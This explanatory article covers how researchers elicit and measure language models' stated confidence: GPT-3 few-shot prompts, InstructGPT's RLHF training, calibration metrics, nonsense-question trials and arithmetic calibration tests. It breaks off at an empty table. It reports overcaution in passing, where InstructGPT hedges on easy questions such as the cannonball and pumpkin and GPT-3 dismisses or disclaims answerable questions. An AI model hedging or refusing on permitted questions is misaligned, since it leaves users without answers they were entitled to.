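# Asking Language Models How Sure They Are: Few-Shot Prompts, Instructions and the Limits of Self-Report

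## Confidence, calibration and the two ways of prompting a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. If the text is a question, the continuation is usually an answer, and the user can then ask how confident the model is in that answer. Keeling and Street (2024) give an example in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. A user types "Who directed Fight Club?" and the model outputs "David Fincher". The user then asks how confident the model is that Fincher directed the film, and the model outputs "75%".

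Most readers would want that figure to work like a weather forecast. When a good forecaster gives a 75% chance of rain, it should rain about three-quarters of the time, and about three-quarters of the answers a model gives with 75% confidence should likewise be right. The figure would then help a user decide which answers to check. Researchers use the term *stated confidence* for confidence that a model writes out as text, whether as a number or in words such as "fairly sure". Many papers call this "verbalized confidence".

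A reader might also want "75%" to report a degree of belief that the model had before anyone asked, which is a stronger requirement. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it literally, and that such degrees of belief plausibly exist, though the evidence is inconclusive. They add that even if models do have them, current methods may not measure them. Good calibration doesn't settle the question, because a model might produce well-matched figures merely by imitating the way a careful person talks. Anyone with a list of stated confidences and a record of which answers were right can test the weather-forecast reading, which needs no theory of machine belief.

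### Next-token prediction and token probabilities

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given any sequence of tokens, the model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next, and these probabilities sum to 1. In training, an algorithm compares the estimates with the token that actually came next in a text, then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token a little more probable. A *base model* has had only this training.

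A language model generates text through a series of weighted random draws. After "Who directed Fight Club?", the first draw may produce "David". The program then appends "David" to the question and runs the model again, and the next draw may produce "Fincher".

The reply "75%" is also randomly sampled, so it involves two numbers that are easy to confuse. One is the stated confidence, the 75 that the user reads on the screen. The other is the *token probability*, the probability that the model assigned to a piece of text as the next output. A model might give a probability of 0.3 to beginning its reply with "75" and 0.25 to beginning it with "90", but neither value is the probability that Fincher directed the film. A user who asks twice may also get two different stated confidences, which Keeling and Street consider a difficulty for inferring a belief from a single reply.

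It might seem better to ignore what the model writes and look up the token probability of the answer itself. For an answer *s* made of several tokens, following a question *x*, the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of the parts:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

where $s_i$ is the *i*-th token and $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. Length causes trouble straight away. Fifty words at 0.8 each multiply out to about 0.000014, although the model gave a high probability to every one of them. Many researchers therefore take the geometric mean, which in this case brings the figure back to 0.8. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that this correction assumes that longer answers are no more uncertain than shorter ones, and that the assumption holds for some tasks and fails for others.

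The deeper problem is that one fact can be phrased in many ways. A model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is not uncertain about anything that matters to the user. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France assigns 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". Someone who looked only at the most probable string would put the model's confidence at 50%, but the first two answers make the same claim, and its probability is 0.9. If the second answer had been "Rome", 50% would be about right, but the three probabilities would be the same, so they cannot distinguish the two cases by themselves.

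The correct answer to a real question can often be written in many ways. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, includes an item from the trivia dataset TriviaQA that asks who painted "Nude Descending A Staircase". The dataset accepts more than a dozen strings as correct, among them "Marcel Duchamp", "duchamp", "Henri-Robert-Marcel Duchamp" and his pseudonym, "R.Mutt". The token probability of any one of these strings is at best a lower bound on the probability of the answer.

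Multiple-choice questions do not remove the difficulty, although they list the permitted answers. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe how strings for the same concept, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed stock of probability. If only one of them is on the list, the other draws probability away from it, and a wrong option can come out on top. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives the loss a formula. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the listed options and $\mathcal{G}_\ell$ the set of all strings that mean the same as option $\ell$, including $\ell$ itself. Then

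$$\mathrm{SFC} = \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \big( P(\mathcal{G}_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \big)$$

is the probability that the options lose to their own synonyms. There is also a limit on the damage. Competition cannot change which option wins as long as the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose "puddle" has 0.60 and "whirlpool bath" has 0.10. The remaining 0.30 could all belong to synonyms of "whirlpool bath" and it would still lose. With 0.25 against 0.20, and 0.55 unaccounted for, the ranking means very little.

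That guarantee covers only the choice of option. The winning option's probability is still too low by the amount that went to its synonyms, so it can be misleading even when the choice is safe. The usual corrections do not help much here either. On three datasets, Brown and colleagues divided each option's probability by its probability after a neutral cue such as "Answer:". Holtzman and colleagues proposed a similar reweighting, based on how likely each option is in the context of the task without the particular question. Both methods rank options more fairly, but they produce ratios of probabilities, which can exceed 1 and so cannot be read as the chance of being right.

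A more direct remedy is to add up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per question from OPT, a base model with 30 billion parameters, and used a second, smaller model to group them by meaning, counting two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. They then computed the entropy, a standard measure of spread, over the groups instead of the strings. In the Paris example, the entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.33 once "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. On TriviaQA, the model's answers had 3.89 distinct meanings on average for questions it got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. Entropy over the groups also predicted correctness better than entropy over the raw strings. A model's output probabilities therefore contain information about correctness, but extracting it takes repeated sampling and a second model.

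The other way to avoid the problem is to make the model's reply so short that its wording doesn't matter. One can show the model its proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and measure the probability of the token "True", written P(True). Or one can ask it to give its confidence as a number. Both methods depend on the model treating a question about its answer as something to respond to, and before 2020 there was little reason to expect that.

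### Showing the task: GPT-3 and the few-shot prompt

Up to that point, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which meant updating its parameters (also called weights) on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Each new task needed a new dataset. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type, but did not fine-tune it. Instead, they described the task in the prompt, the text that the model continues. They called this *in-context learning*.

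"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" compares three ways of prompting GPT-3. In the *zero-shot* setting, the prompt contains an instruction in plain language and no worked examples. The *one-shot* setting adds a single example. The *few-shot* setting includes as many examples as fit within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. For English-to-French translation, a few-shot prompt would list English sentences with their French translations and end with an untranslated English sentence. The most probable continuation is the missing French. The researchers drew the examples at random from each dataset's training portion. They ran the same comparison on three sets of factual questions, with no documents for the model to consult.

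| Accuracy of GPT-3 | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| WebQuestions | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Natural Questions | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |

The TriviaQA result matched or beat those of systems fine-tuned for the task, but the WebQuestions row is more relevant here. The weights are the same in all three columns, and the worked examples concern other questions, so GPT-3's knowledge of the world did not change as its accuracy rose from 14.4% to 41.5%. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training data, and that the examples let it adapt. Something similar happened on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. The passage alone does not show that the answer must be exactly one word, and many longer continuations are also good English. With several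 fill-in-the-blank examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. With one example it fell to 72.5%, perhaps because a single example did not make the pattern clear.

Examples convey the form of the wanted reply at least as much as its substance. Brown and colleagues leave open whether few-shot prompting teaches a model anything new or only helps it identify a task it encountered in training, and they think the answer probably differs from task to task. In either case, getting a base model to state its confidence this way requires a prompt with examples of questions, answers and confidences. These examples show the model that a confidence should follow each answer, but they also show which confidences are normal. If most of the examples give 90%, then "90%" is a likely continuation for reasons unrelated to the question.

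The GPT-3 paper makes one remark about calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Near the end of its limitations section, it says that GPT-3 "is not necessarily well-calibrated in its predictions on novel inputs", citing as evidence that the model's performance varied much more across standard benchmarks than humans' did. That variation is in accuracy, and a model can be excellent at one task and very poor at another and still be well calibrated, provided that its confidence drops on the second. The remark is therefore best read as a warning, and it leaves open how well GPT-3's confidence, stated or otherwise, matched its results.

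### Asking for the task: InstructGPT and instruction tuning

GPT-3 often failed to carry out a bare request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that when asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more requests for stories. When asked what a certain list in a computer program was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. Both are sensible continuations, since writing prompts on the web often appear in lists and exam questions often come with options. Similarly, GPT-3 might continue "How sure are you?" with an answer or with the next line of a questionnaire.

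*Instruction tuning* is further training that makes a model carry out requests. Ouyang and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, whom they call labelers. They trained the model in three steps.

First, the labelers wrote good responses to prompts, some their own and some from OpenAI's customers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these responses, using about 13,000 prompts.

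Next came comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeler saw between four and nine outputs and ranked them from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a separate *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward $r$. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big( r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) \big)$$

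averaged over all pairs. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, here the estimated probability that a labeler prefers the first response. If the two rewards are equal the estimate is one half, and if the first is higher by 2 the estimate is about 0.88.

The last step was reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model produced responses to about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model's weights to raise the scores. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its state after the first step, since a model trained only to raise its scores tends to produce high-scoring responses that read badly. Researchers call the second and third steps together *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT.

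Labelers preferred the output of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. GPT-3 did better when the researchers added a carefully chosen few-shot prompt to the request, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Users therefore no longer needed a page of examples, and could ask the model how sure it was and expect a reply.

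The paper tested something close to this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In one version, the prompt told the model to respond with "I have no comment" when it was not certain of the correct answer. InstructGPT tended to give no information rather than confidently state a falsehood, and GPT-3 was worse at this. The instruction about certainty therefore had some effect on the instruction-tuned model, but the result does not show how closely its "no comment" replies matched the questions it would have got wrong.

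Nobody compares the model's confidence with its rate of success in any of the three steps. The reward depends on what labelers like, and they liked caution because their instructions told them to reward epistemic humility. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens if one fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the outcome, and went on to discuss the size, weight and density of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues think the pumpkin would very likely explode. The hedging seems to come from the labelers' taste. If they had preferred a confident tone, the same procedure would presumably have produced one without changing the model's chance of being right about the pumpkin.

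Ouyang and colleagues write that measuring honesty would require comparing a model's output with its "belief" about the correct answer, which they had no way to infer. They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the statements in the output were correct. Later researchers use the word *faithfulness* for a related idea, the agreement between the confidence a model expresses and its internal or sampled uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right.

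### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists three places to look for a model's confidence: the token probabilities, the stated confidence, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. These may disagree, and a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities but poorly calibrated stated confidences, or the reverse. Whichever source is used, the standard measures of calibration need only a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer and a verdict of right or wrong.

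*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every *p*, a fraction *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *p* are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its average level. A model can have either without the other.

The commonest measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. One sorts the *N* answers into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ with similar confidence, takes the gap between the average confidence and the accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

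$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \big| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

Perfect calibration gives 0. The *Brier score* does without groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

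Researchers measure discrimination alone with the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong answer, counting ties as one half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The grouped entropy of Kuhn and colleagues reached 0.83 on TriviaQA.

Suppose that a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Here is how it would score with three different patterns of confidence.

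| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 80% on the right answers, 30% on the wrong ones | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1 |

If the model states 90% confidence for all ten answers, they form a single group with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6. The model is overconfident, and the ECE is 0.30. Each of the six right answers adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier sum, and each of the four wrong answers adds 0.9² = 0.81. The sum is 3.30, so the Brier score is 0.33.

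If the model reports 60% confidence for every answer, its confidence equals its accuracy and the ECE is 0. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for spotting errors because the four wrong answers have the same confidence as the six right ones. A user with time to check four answers might as well choose them at random.

The mixed pattern is the reverse. Every wrong answer has lower confidence than every right one, so a user who checked everything under 50% would catch all four mistakes. But all the answers marked 80% are right, and none of those marked 30% are. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 for six answers and 0.3 for four, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24, not much better than the overconfident model's.

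The Brier score puts the mixed pattern well ahead because it responds to both properties. When all the answers in a group share the same confidence, the score splits exactly into two sums:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N} \big( \mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m) \big)^2 + \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big(1 - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big)$$

The first sum is a penalty for poor calibration, and the second is a penalty for groups that mix right and wrong answers. When every answer is given 90% confidence, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.24. When every answer is given 60%, they are 0 and 0.24. For the mixed pattern they are 0.06 and 0, because each group contains only right answers or only wrong ones. A model's overall accuracy is enough information to eliminate the first penalty, but eliminating the second requires information about individual questions.

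Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that the ECE depends on how one groups the answers, and that researchers rarely justify their choice. If all ten answers in the mixed pattern go into a single group, the average confidence is (6 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.60, which equals the accuracy, so the ECE drops from 0.24 to 0 even though the model hasn't changed. They also note that giving the overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer pushes the ECE towards zero, as in the second row of the table. A low ECE alone is weak evidence that a model's confidence in a given answer is informative, so it is best read alongside the AUROC or the Brier score. The AUROC doesn't change if the same amount is subtracted from every confidence, so a high value doesn't show that answers given with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time.

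Calibration is not hard to measure on questions with short answers, and most public benchmarks already provide a way to mark those answers right or wrong. Yet model developers seldom publish the figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration measurements. They present the review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. Most of what is known about the stated confidence of recent models therefore comes from outside researchers, who choose their own questions and write their own prompts.

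## Early trials: asking GPT-3 to admit what it does not know

In the summer of 2020 OpenAI gave some outside users early access to GPT-3, which was then only a base model. Kevin Lacker, in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), began each session with a prompt of ordinary questions and answers, the first about life expectancy in the United States. GPT-3 did well on simple facts, but it answered absurd questions just as fluently. It answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that jumping from Hawaii to seventeen takes two rainbows. Lacker wrote that GPT-3 didn't quite know how to call a question nonsense and didn't know how to say "I don't know."

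Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, blamed the prompt. Lacker's examples gave no hint that the character answering the questions ever turned one down. Cammarata wrote of GPT-3 that "it's trying to complete what it thinks the AI would do", rather than trying to be right. He added a short prelude about a conversation between a human and "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, followed by two examples of nonsense questions. With this prompt, GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to nonsense.

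Arram Sabeti, in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020), tried Cammarata's prompt on the question about bonks and looked up the token probabilities. GPT-3 gave "yo" a 35.91% probability of being the first token of the reply. The next most probable token, "A", had 17.50% and led to "A quoit has two bonks." Sabeti concluded that the model was pretty sure the question was nonsense, which seems too strong. He had set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, to zero, so the program always picked the most probable one. But 64% of the probability went to other first tokens, and most of those presumably led to some number of bonks. With ordinary random sampling, the prompt might have failed on this question more often than it worked.

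### Sabeti's test

For a fuller test, Sabeti wrote a prompt with thirteen worked examples. Eight asked sensible questions, such as the atomic number of gold, and gave correct answers. The other five asked nonsense questions, such as the square root of banana, and gave the answer "yo be real". He put each test question at the end of the prompt in place of the previous one, so GPT-3's earlier replies could not influence later ones. He again set the temperature to zero.

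| Type of question | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Sensible: common facts | 10 of 10 |
| Sensible: less common or more complicated | 8 of 10 |
| Sensible: about physically impossible things | 6 of 6 |
| Sensible: unknowable | 5 of 10 |
| Nonsense: random letters and numbers | 2 of 2 |
| Nonsense: made-up words | 2 of 2 |
| Nonsense: real words in a meaningless order | 5 of 5 |
| Nonsense: category errors | 5 of 6 |

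That makes 29 of 36 sensible questions and 14 of 15 nonsense ones. The only nonsense question GPT-3 failed to reject was "How do I calculate the volume of a square?", for which it supplied a formula. It replied "yo be real" when asked how many eyes a foot has or how many kidneys a pencil has, but it gave normal answers about the eyes of a chicken and the kidneys of a cow, so it wasn't rejecting every question about body parts.

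GPT-3 correctly accepted all six questions about physically impossible things as sensible, but it got four of them wrong. For example, it answered that a person can walk to Mars and that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox. The absence of "yo be real" therefore did not show that an answer was correct.

The unknowable questions bear most directly on confidence, but their score is hard to interpret. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when asked for Larry Page's Gmail password and when asked what Cleopatra ate for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar. Sabeti counts these replies as errors because the questions make sense. When asked who will win the World Series in 2055, GPT-3 answered that the New York Yankees will, and Sabeti counts this as a success because it accepted the question. Someone who wanted the model to admit ignorance would score these replies the other way round. Under the prompt,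 GPT-3 could only answer a question or call it nonsense, and Sabeti suggests that it would be interesting to see whether the model could learn to distinguish questions it can't answer from nonsense.

One of the common factual questions shows how much GPT-3's replies depended on the examples. When Sabeti first asked "How does a computer hard drive work?", GPT-3 replied "yo be real". "Yo" was twice as probable as the next most likely first token, "A". When Sabeti typed in "A" himself, GPT-3 continued with a correct statement that a hard drive uses a magnetic field to store data. He then noticed that both of the examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. One was about how to sporkle a morgle, and the other was Lacker's question about rainbows. After he added two sensible "How" questions, about changing a tire and how a radio works, GPT-3 answered that a hard drive stores data on a spinning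 disk, and "yo" was no longer among the ten most probable first tokens.

Neither new example contains information about hard drives, and GPT-3 could produce a correct answer before Sabeti added them, so the first "yo be real" was a poor guide to what the model could answer. Sabeti's diagnosis is plausible, but a single before-and-after comparison doesn't establish it. "How does a radio work?" shares its subject as well as its first word with the hard-drive question, and may have helped by showing that questions about how machines work are normal. Adding only the tire example would have been a cleaner test. The 10 of 10 in the table counts the hard-drive question as a success. On the first attempt, the score was 9 of 10, and the total for sensible questions was 28 of 36.

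Sabeti next rewrote four of his nonsense examples as sensible questions with similar wording, and tried new wordings when a rewrite failed. GPT-3 answered that the square root of 16 is 4. It replied "yo be real" to "How do you spackle a wall?", to three different questions about rainbows in Hawaii, and to two about where one learns to play the piano. It finally answered "Practice." to "How do I learn to play piano?" Six of the eight rewrites failed, and none of them are in the totals. Including them would lower the score on sensible questions from 81% to 70%. But 70% isn't the true rate either, since Sabeti chose the rewrites to be difficult. There may be no single true rate, because the score depends so heavily on which questions the tester thinks of.

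The samples are also small. Even if the questions had been selected at random, 14 successes out of 15 would be compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 70% to 99%, and 5 out of 10 with anything from 24% to 76%. The share of "yo be real" replies that are wrong also depends on the mixture of questions. Leaving out the unknowable questions, Sabeti's prompt got that reply for 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 2 of 26 sensible ones. If those rates held for a user whose questions were 1% nonsense, about 9 nonsense questions and 76 sensible ones out of 1,000 would get the reply. Roughly eight of every nine such replies would be wrong, even though the test score was 38 out of 41.

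The prelude also makes nonsense easier to detect, because anyone who has read it expects some. To become 80% sure that a question is nonsense, a careful reader who expects one nonsense question in 10,000 needs evidence about 40,000 times as likely to occur in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. A reader who expects one in three needs evidence only 8 times as likely, and an odd pair of words might supply it. Success with the prompt is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than an unprompted objection would be.

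The trial shows that GPT-3 could produce the behaviour at all, which takes very few questions to establish. Sabeti points out that a tester can prove that GPT-3 can do something but not that it can't, since a slightly different prompt may do much better. The absurd answers Lacker got therefore didn't show that the model was incapable of objecting. To find out how often it would object at the right moment, a tester would have to fix the prompt in advance and draw many questions by a rule that doesn't depend on the tester's imagination.

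In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published 157 tests from August 2020, about three times as many as Sabeti's. A colleague ran most of them twice, once at temperature zero and once with some randomness, which gives some idea of whether a reply changes with the settings. But the examples were still devised individually, so even with more of them, there is no obvious population of questions to which the score applies.

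### A bare instruction, and a third possible reply

In 2022, Simon Willison's *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions* shared a version of the prompt without examples. A user called rictic had offered it in response to complaints that GPT-3 gave realistic-sounding answers to nonsense. It introduces a series of questions and instructs the model to answer "yo be real" if they are nonsense, and to answer them properly if they concern something that actually happened. In a continuing session, however, the earlier questions and replies remain in the text and can act as examples.

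By March 2022, "GPT-3" could also mean an instruction-tuned model. The trials of 2020 all used the base model, because OpenAI did not yet offer an instruction-tuned one. Outsiders could easily misunderstand the change. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a blog post from that month, quotes OpenAI's statement that contractors had labelled data for InstructGPT, and infers that they were correcting GPT-3's answers by hand. The author then retried questions that GPT-3 had got wrong in January. But the contractors' labels were used to train the model, and training can change its answers even to questions that no contractor saw.

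Users who tried rictic's prompt in 2022 reported running it on text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model. The prompt's apparent success without examples therefore doesn't show that it would have worked on the 2020 base model. The results also aren't directly comparable with Sabeti's, because both the prompt and the model had changed.

Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, largely regardless of whether they made sense. He also saw a flaw in the prompt, since in everyday speech "yo be real" can be a fair response to a sensible question that nobody could be expected to answer. He therefore allowed a third reply, "I don't know", for meaningful questions the model couldn't answer, and added three examples, one for each type of reply. He doesn't name the version of GPT-3 he used. The date, June 2022, makes an instruction-tuned version likely but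 not certain.

He asked about 25 questions and published all of them. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to three meaningful ones, including whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. These replies support his suspicion. But GPT-3 also distinguished sensibly between two equally unusual questions, replying "I don't know" when asked for the name of the prophet Amos's mother and "yo be real" when asked for the name of Amos's pet lobster.

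Many of the "I don't know" replies were to questions that Davis considers quite easy, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. GPT-3 gave a definite answer to seven questions and got five right. One of its mistakes was to say that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on April 7, 2024, after correctly saying the same of April 8. From this very small sample, Davis concludes that GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance at telling the three categories apart but was "certainly not reliable".

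Davis also ran some of the questions with rictic's exact prompt. Those that had received "yo be real" received it again, while those that had received "I don't know" now received wrong answers. This makes the disclaimers on easy questions look more reasonable. Confidence should reflect the model's own chance of success, and if the model would get a question wrong, a user should want it to reply "I don't know", even if a person would find the question easy. Davis left these results out of his write-up and doesn't say how many questions he reran, so they are only a hint. They suggest that a better way to score such a test is to make the model answer every question it has disclaimed and count how many it gets right.

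### How the examples bias the answer

Gwern Branwen, a writer whom Sabeti credits with the name "uncertainty prompts", also wrote a few-shot prompt that asks for confidence, using examples that pair answers with confidences. This gets a graded judgment from a base model, whereas "yo be real" is all or nothing, but each example still influences the confidences the model gives. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022) later tested few-shot confidence on arithmetic questions in a controlled experiment.

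*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) studied such precedents systematically. It measured the accuracy of three sizes of GPT-3 and its predecessor GPT-2, all base models, on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. In one experiment, the smallest GPT-3, with 2.7 billion parameters, was given four labelled reviews and asked to label a new one. Changing only the order of the four reviews could move accuracy from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%. The choice of reviews and the layout of the prompt also made large differences. The instability remained with sixteen examples and could also occur in larger models.

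Zhao and colleagues trace it to three biases. The model favours labels that are frequent among the examples, labels that come near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in its training data. Position can outweigh frequency. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. On factual questions, the small model also repeated answers from the examples too often. With four examples in the prompt, 50.2% of its answers repeated an example answer, when only 24.7% should have.

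These results suggest another explanation for GPT-3's response to Sabeti's hard-drive question. His two new examples, which both had ordinary answers, came right before the test question and may have made GPT-3 more inclined to answer any question, whether or not it began with "How". The effect can't have been overwhelming, since GPT-3 still replied "yo be real" to the nonsense questions he tried afterwards. Branwen's prompt would presumably be open to the same biases, although Zhao and colleagues did not test confidence labels.

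They measure the bias by giving the model an input with no content. They keep the prompt and its examples but put "N/A" where the new review should go. An unbiased model would give "Positive" and "Negative" 50% each. With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Let $\hat{p}_{\mathrm{cf}}$ be the list of label probabilities for this content-free input, and $\hat{p}$ the list for a real input, each scaled to sum to 1. The corrected scores are

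$$\hat{q} = \mathrm{softmax}(W\hat{p} + b), \qquad W = \mathrm{diag}(\hat{p}_{\mathrm{cf}})^{-1}, \qquad b = 0$$

The matrix $W$ divides each label's probability by its probability for the input "N/A". The softmax function then turns the results into positive numbers that sum to 1 without changing their order, so the label with the largest ratio is chosen. Suppose a review gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative". The ratios are 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05, so the corrected label is "Negative". "Positive" now needs more than 61.8% to be chosen. Brown and colleagues had also divided by the probability after a neutral cue, but here the worked examples stay in the prompt, so the division accounts for the bias they create. In practice, Zhao and colleagues average over three content-free inputs, including an empty string.

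The correction needs no additional labelled data and often helps a great deal. When the largest GPT-3 sorted news stories into four topics, with four examples in the prompt, the correction raised its average accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation across different sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3. On a test of factual recall, also with four examples, the correction made almost no difference to the same model's accuracy (62.0% before and 61.8% after).

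A correction of this kind would catch a general bias towards "yo be real" in Sabeti's prompt, but it could miss one that depends on the question. "N/A" doesn't begin with "How", so it may not trigger the same bias as a question that does. A content-free input such as "How does N/A work?" would be a better probe. Zhao and colleagues did something similar for factual recall, replacing only the subject of a sentence to give the model "N/A was born in".

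Zhao and colleagues call their method *contextual calibration*, using the word in the sense of correcting a weighing scale that reads two kilos when empty. They want to remove GPT-3's bias towards certain answers, which they state is a different goal from matching confidence to accuracy. Under their formula, if GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 100%, the ratios would be 1.62 and 0, and the softmax would turn them into 83% and 17%. A model that was certain and always right would therefore come out as 83% confident. Zhao and colleagues use the corrected scores only to choose a label, and they evaluate the method by its accuracy, so their results don't show how well any of GPT-3's probabilities matched its chance of being right.

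## Controlled tests on models without instruction tuning

Arithmetic avoids the main weakness of the early trials because a program can generate any number of questions of a given kind and mark the answers. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans used arithmetic to test whether GPT-3 could state how likely its answers were to be right. They used the 175-billion-parameter base model because smaller models got so few answers right that a confidence of 0% for everything would have looked reasonably calibrated.

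The CalibratedMath test consists of 21 tasks in three groups. The seven Add-subtract tasks include addition, subtraction, rounding and continuing a sequence. The eight Multiply-divide tasks include remainders, percentages and fractions. The six Multi-answer tasks have more than one correct answer, as in "Name any prime number smaller than 100". Most tasks have sub-tasks that differ in the number of digits and the number format (1000 or 1,000). Add-subtract has 109 sub-tasks, and GPT-3's accuracy varied widely between them.

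### Labels from GPT-3's own record

Lin and colleagues wanted to fine-tune GPT-3 on answers paired with suitable confidences. It isn't obvious what confidence suits a single answer, so they used GPT-3's success rate on similar questions. For each Add-subtract sub-task, they generated 100 questions, collected GPT-3's answers and calculated the percentage that were right. If 59% were right, they labelled every answer in that sub-task "59%". This produced about 10,000 labelled answers. In a second version, they replaced the percentages with five words, each covering a 20-point range.

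Right and wrong answers in the same sub-task carry the same label. GPT-3 correctly rounded 57,368 to 57,400, but the label on that answer is 19% because most of its answers to questions of that kind were wrong. A model that learned the labels perfectly would be well calibrated on these questions, yet it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones within a sub-task. Lin and colleagues accept that the labels can be poor for individual questions. They mainly wanted to know whether calibration would carry over to kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning.

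They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the Add-subtract answers and tested it on the other two groups, Multi-answer and Multiply-divide. The fine-tuned model rated answers that GPT-3 had given before any fine-tuning. Multi-answer questions were much easier for GPT-3 than Add-subtract questions. Its median accuracy across sub-tasks was 65% on Multi-answer and 21% on Add-subtract, so good calibration on Multi-answer required a large rise in average confidence. Multiply-divide was slightly harder than Add-subtract.

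The researchers compared the stated percentages with three alternatives. The first was the token probability of GPT-3's answer, which needs no training. For the second, a version of P(True), they fine-tuned GPT-3 on the same answers, each marked true or false, and then measured the probability of "True" after each new answer. The third was a constant confidence, set to the value that scored best on the training questions. The calibration error in the table below is a form of ECE in which every group contains the same number of answers.

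| | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
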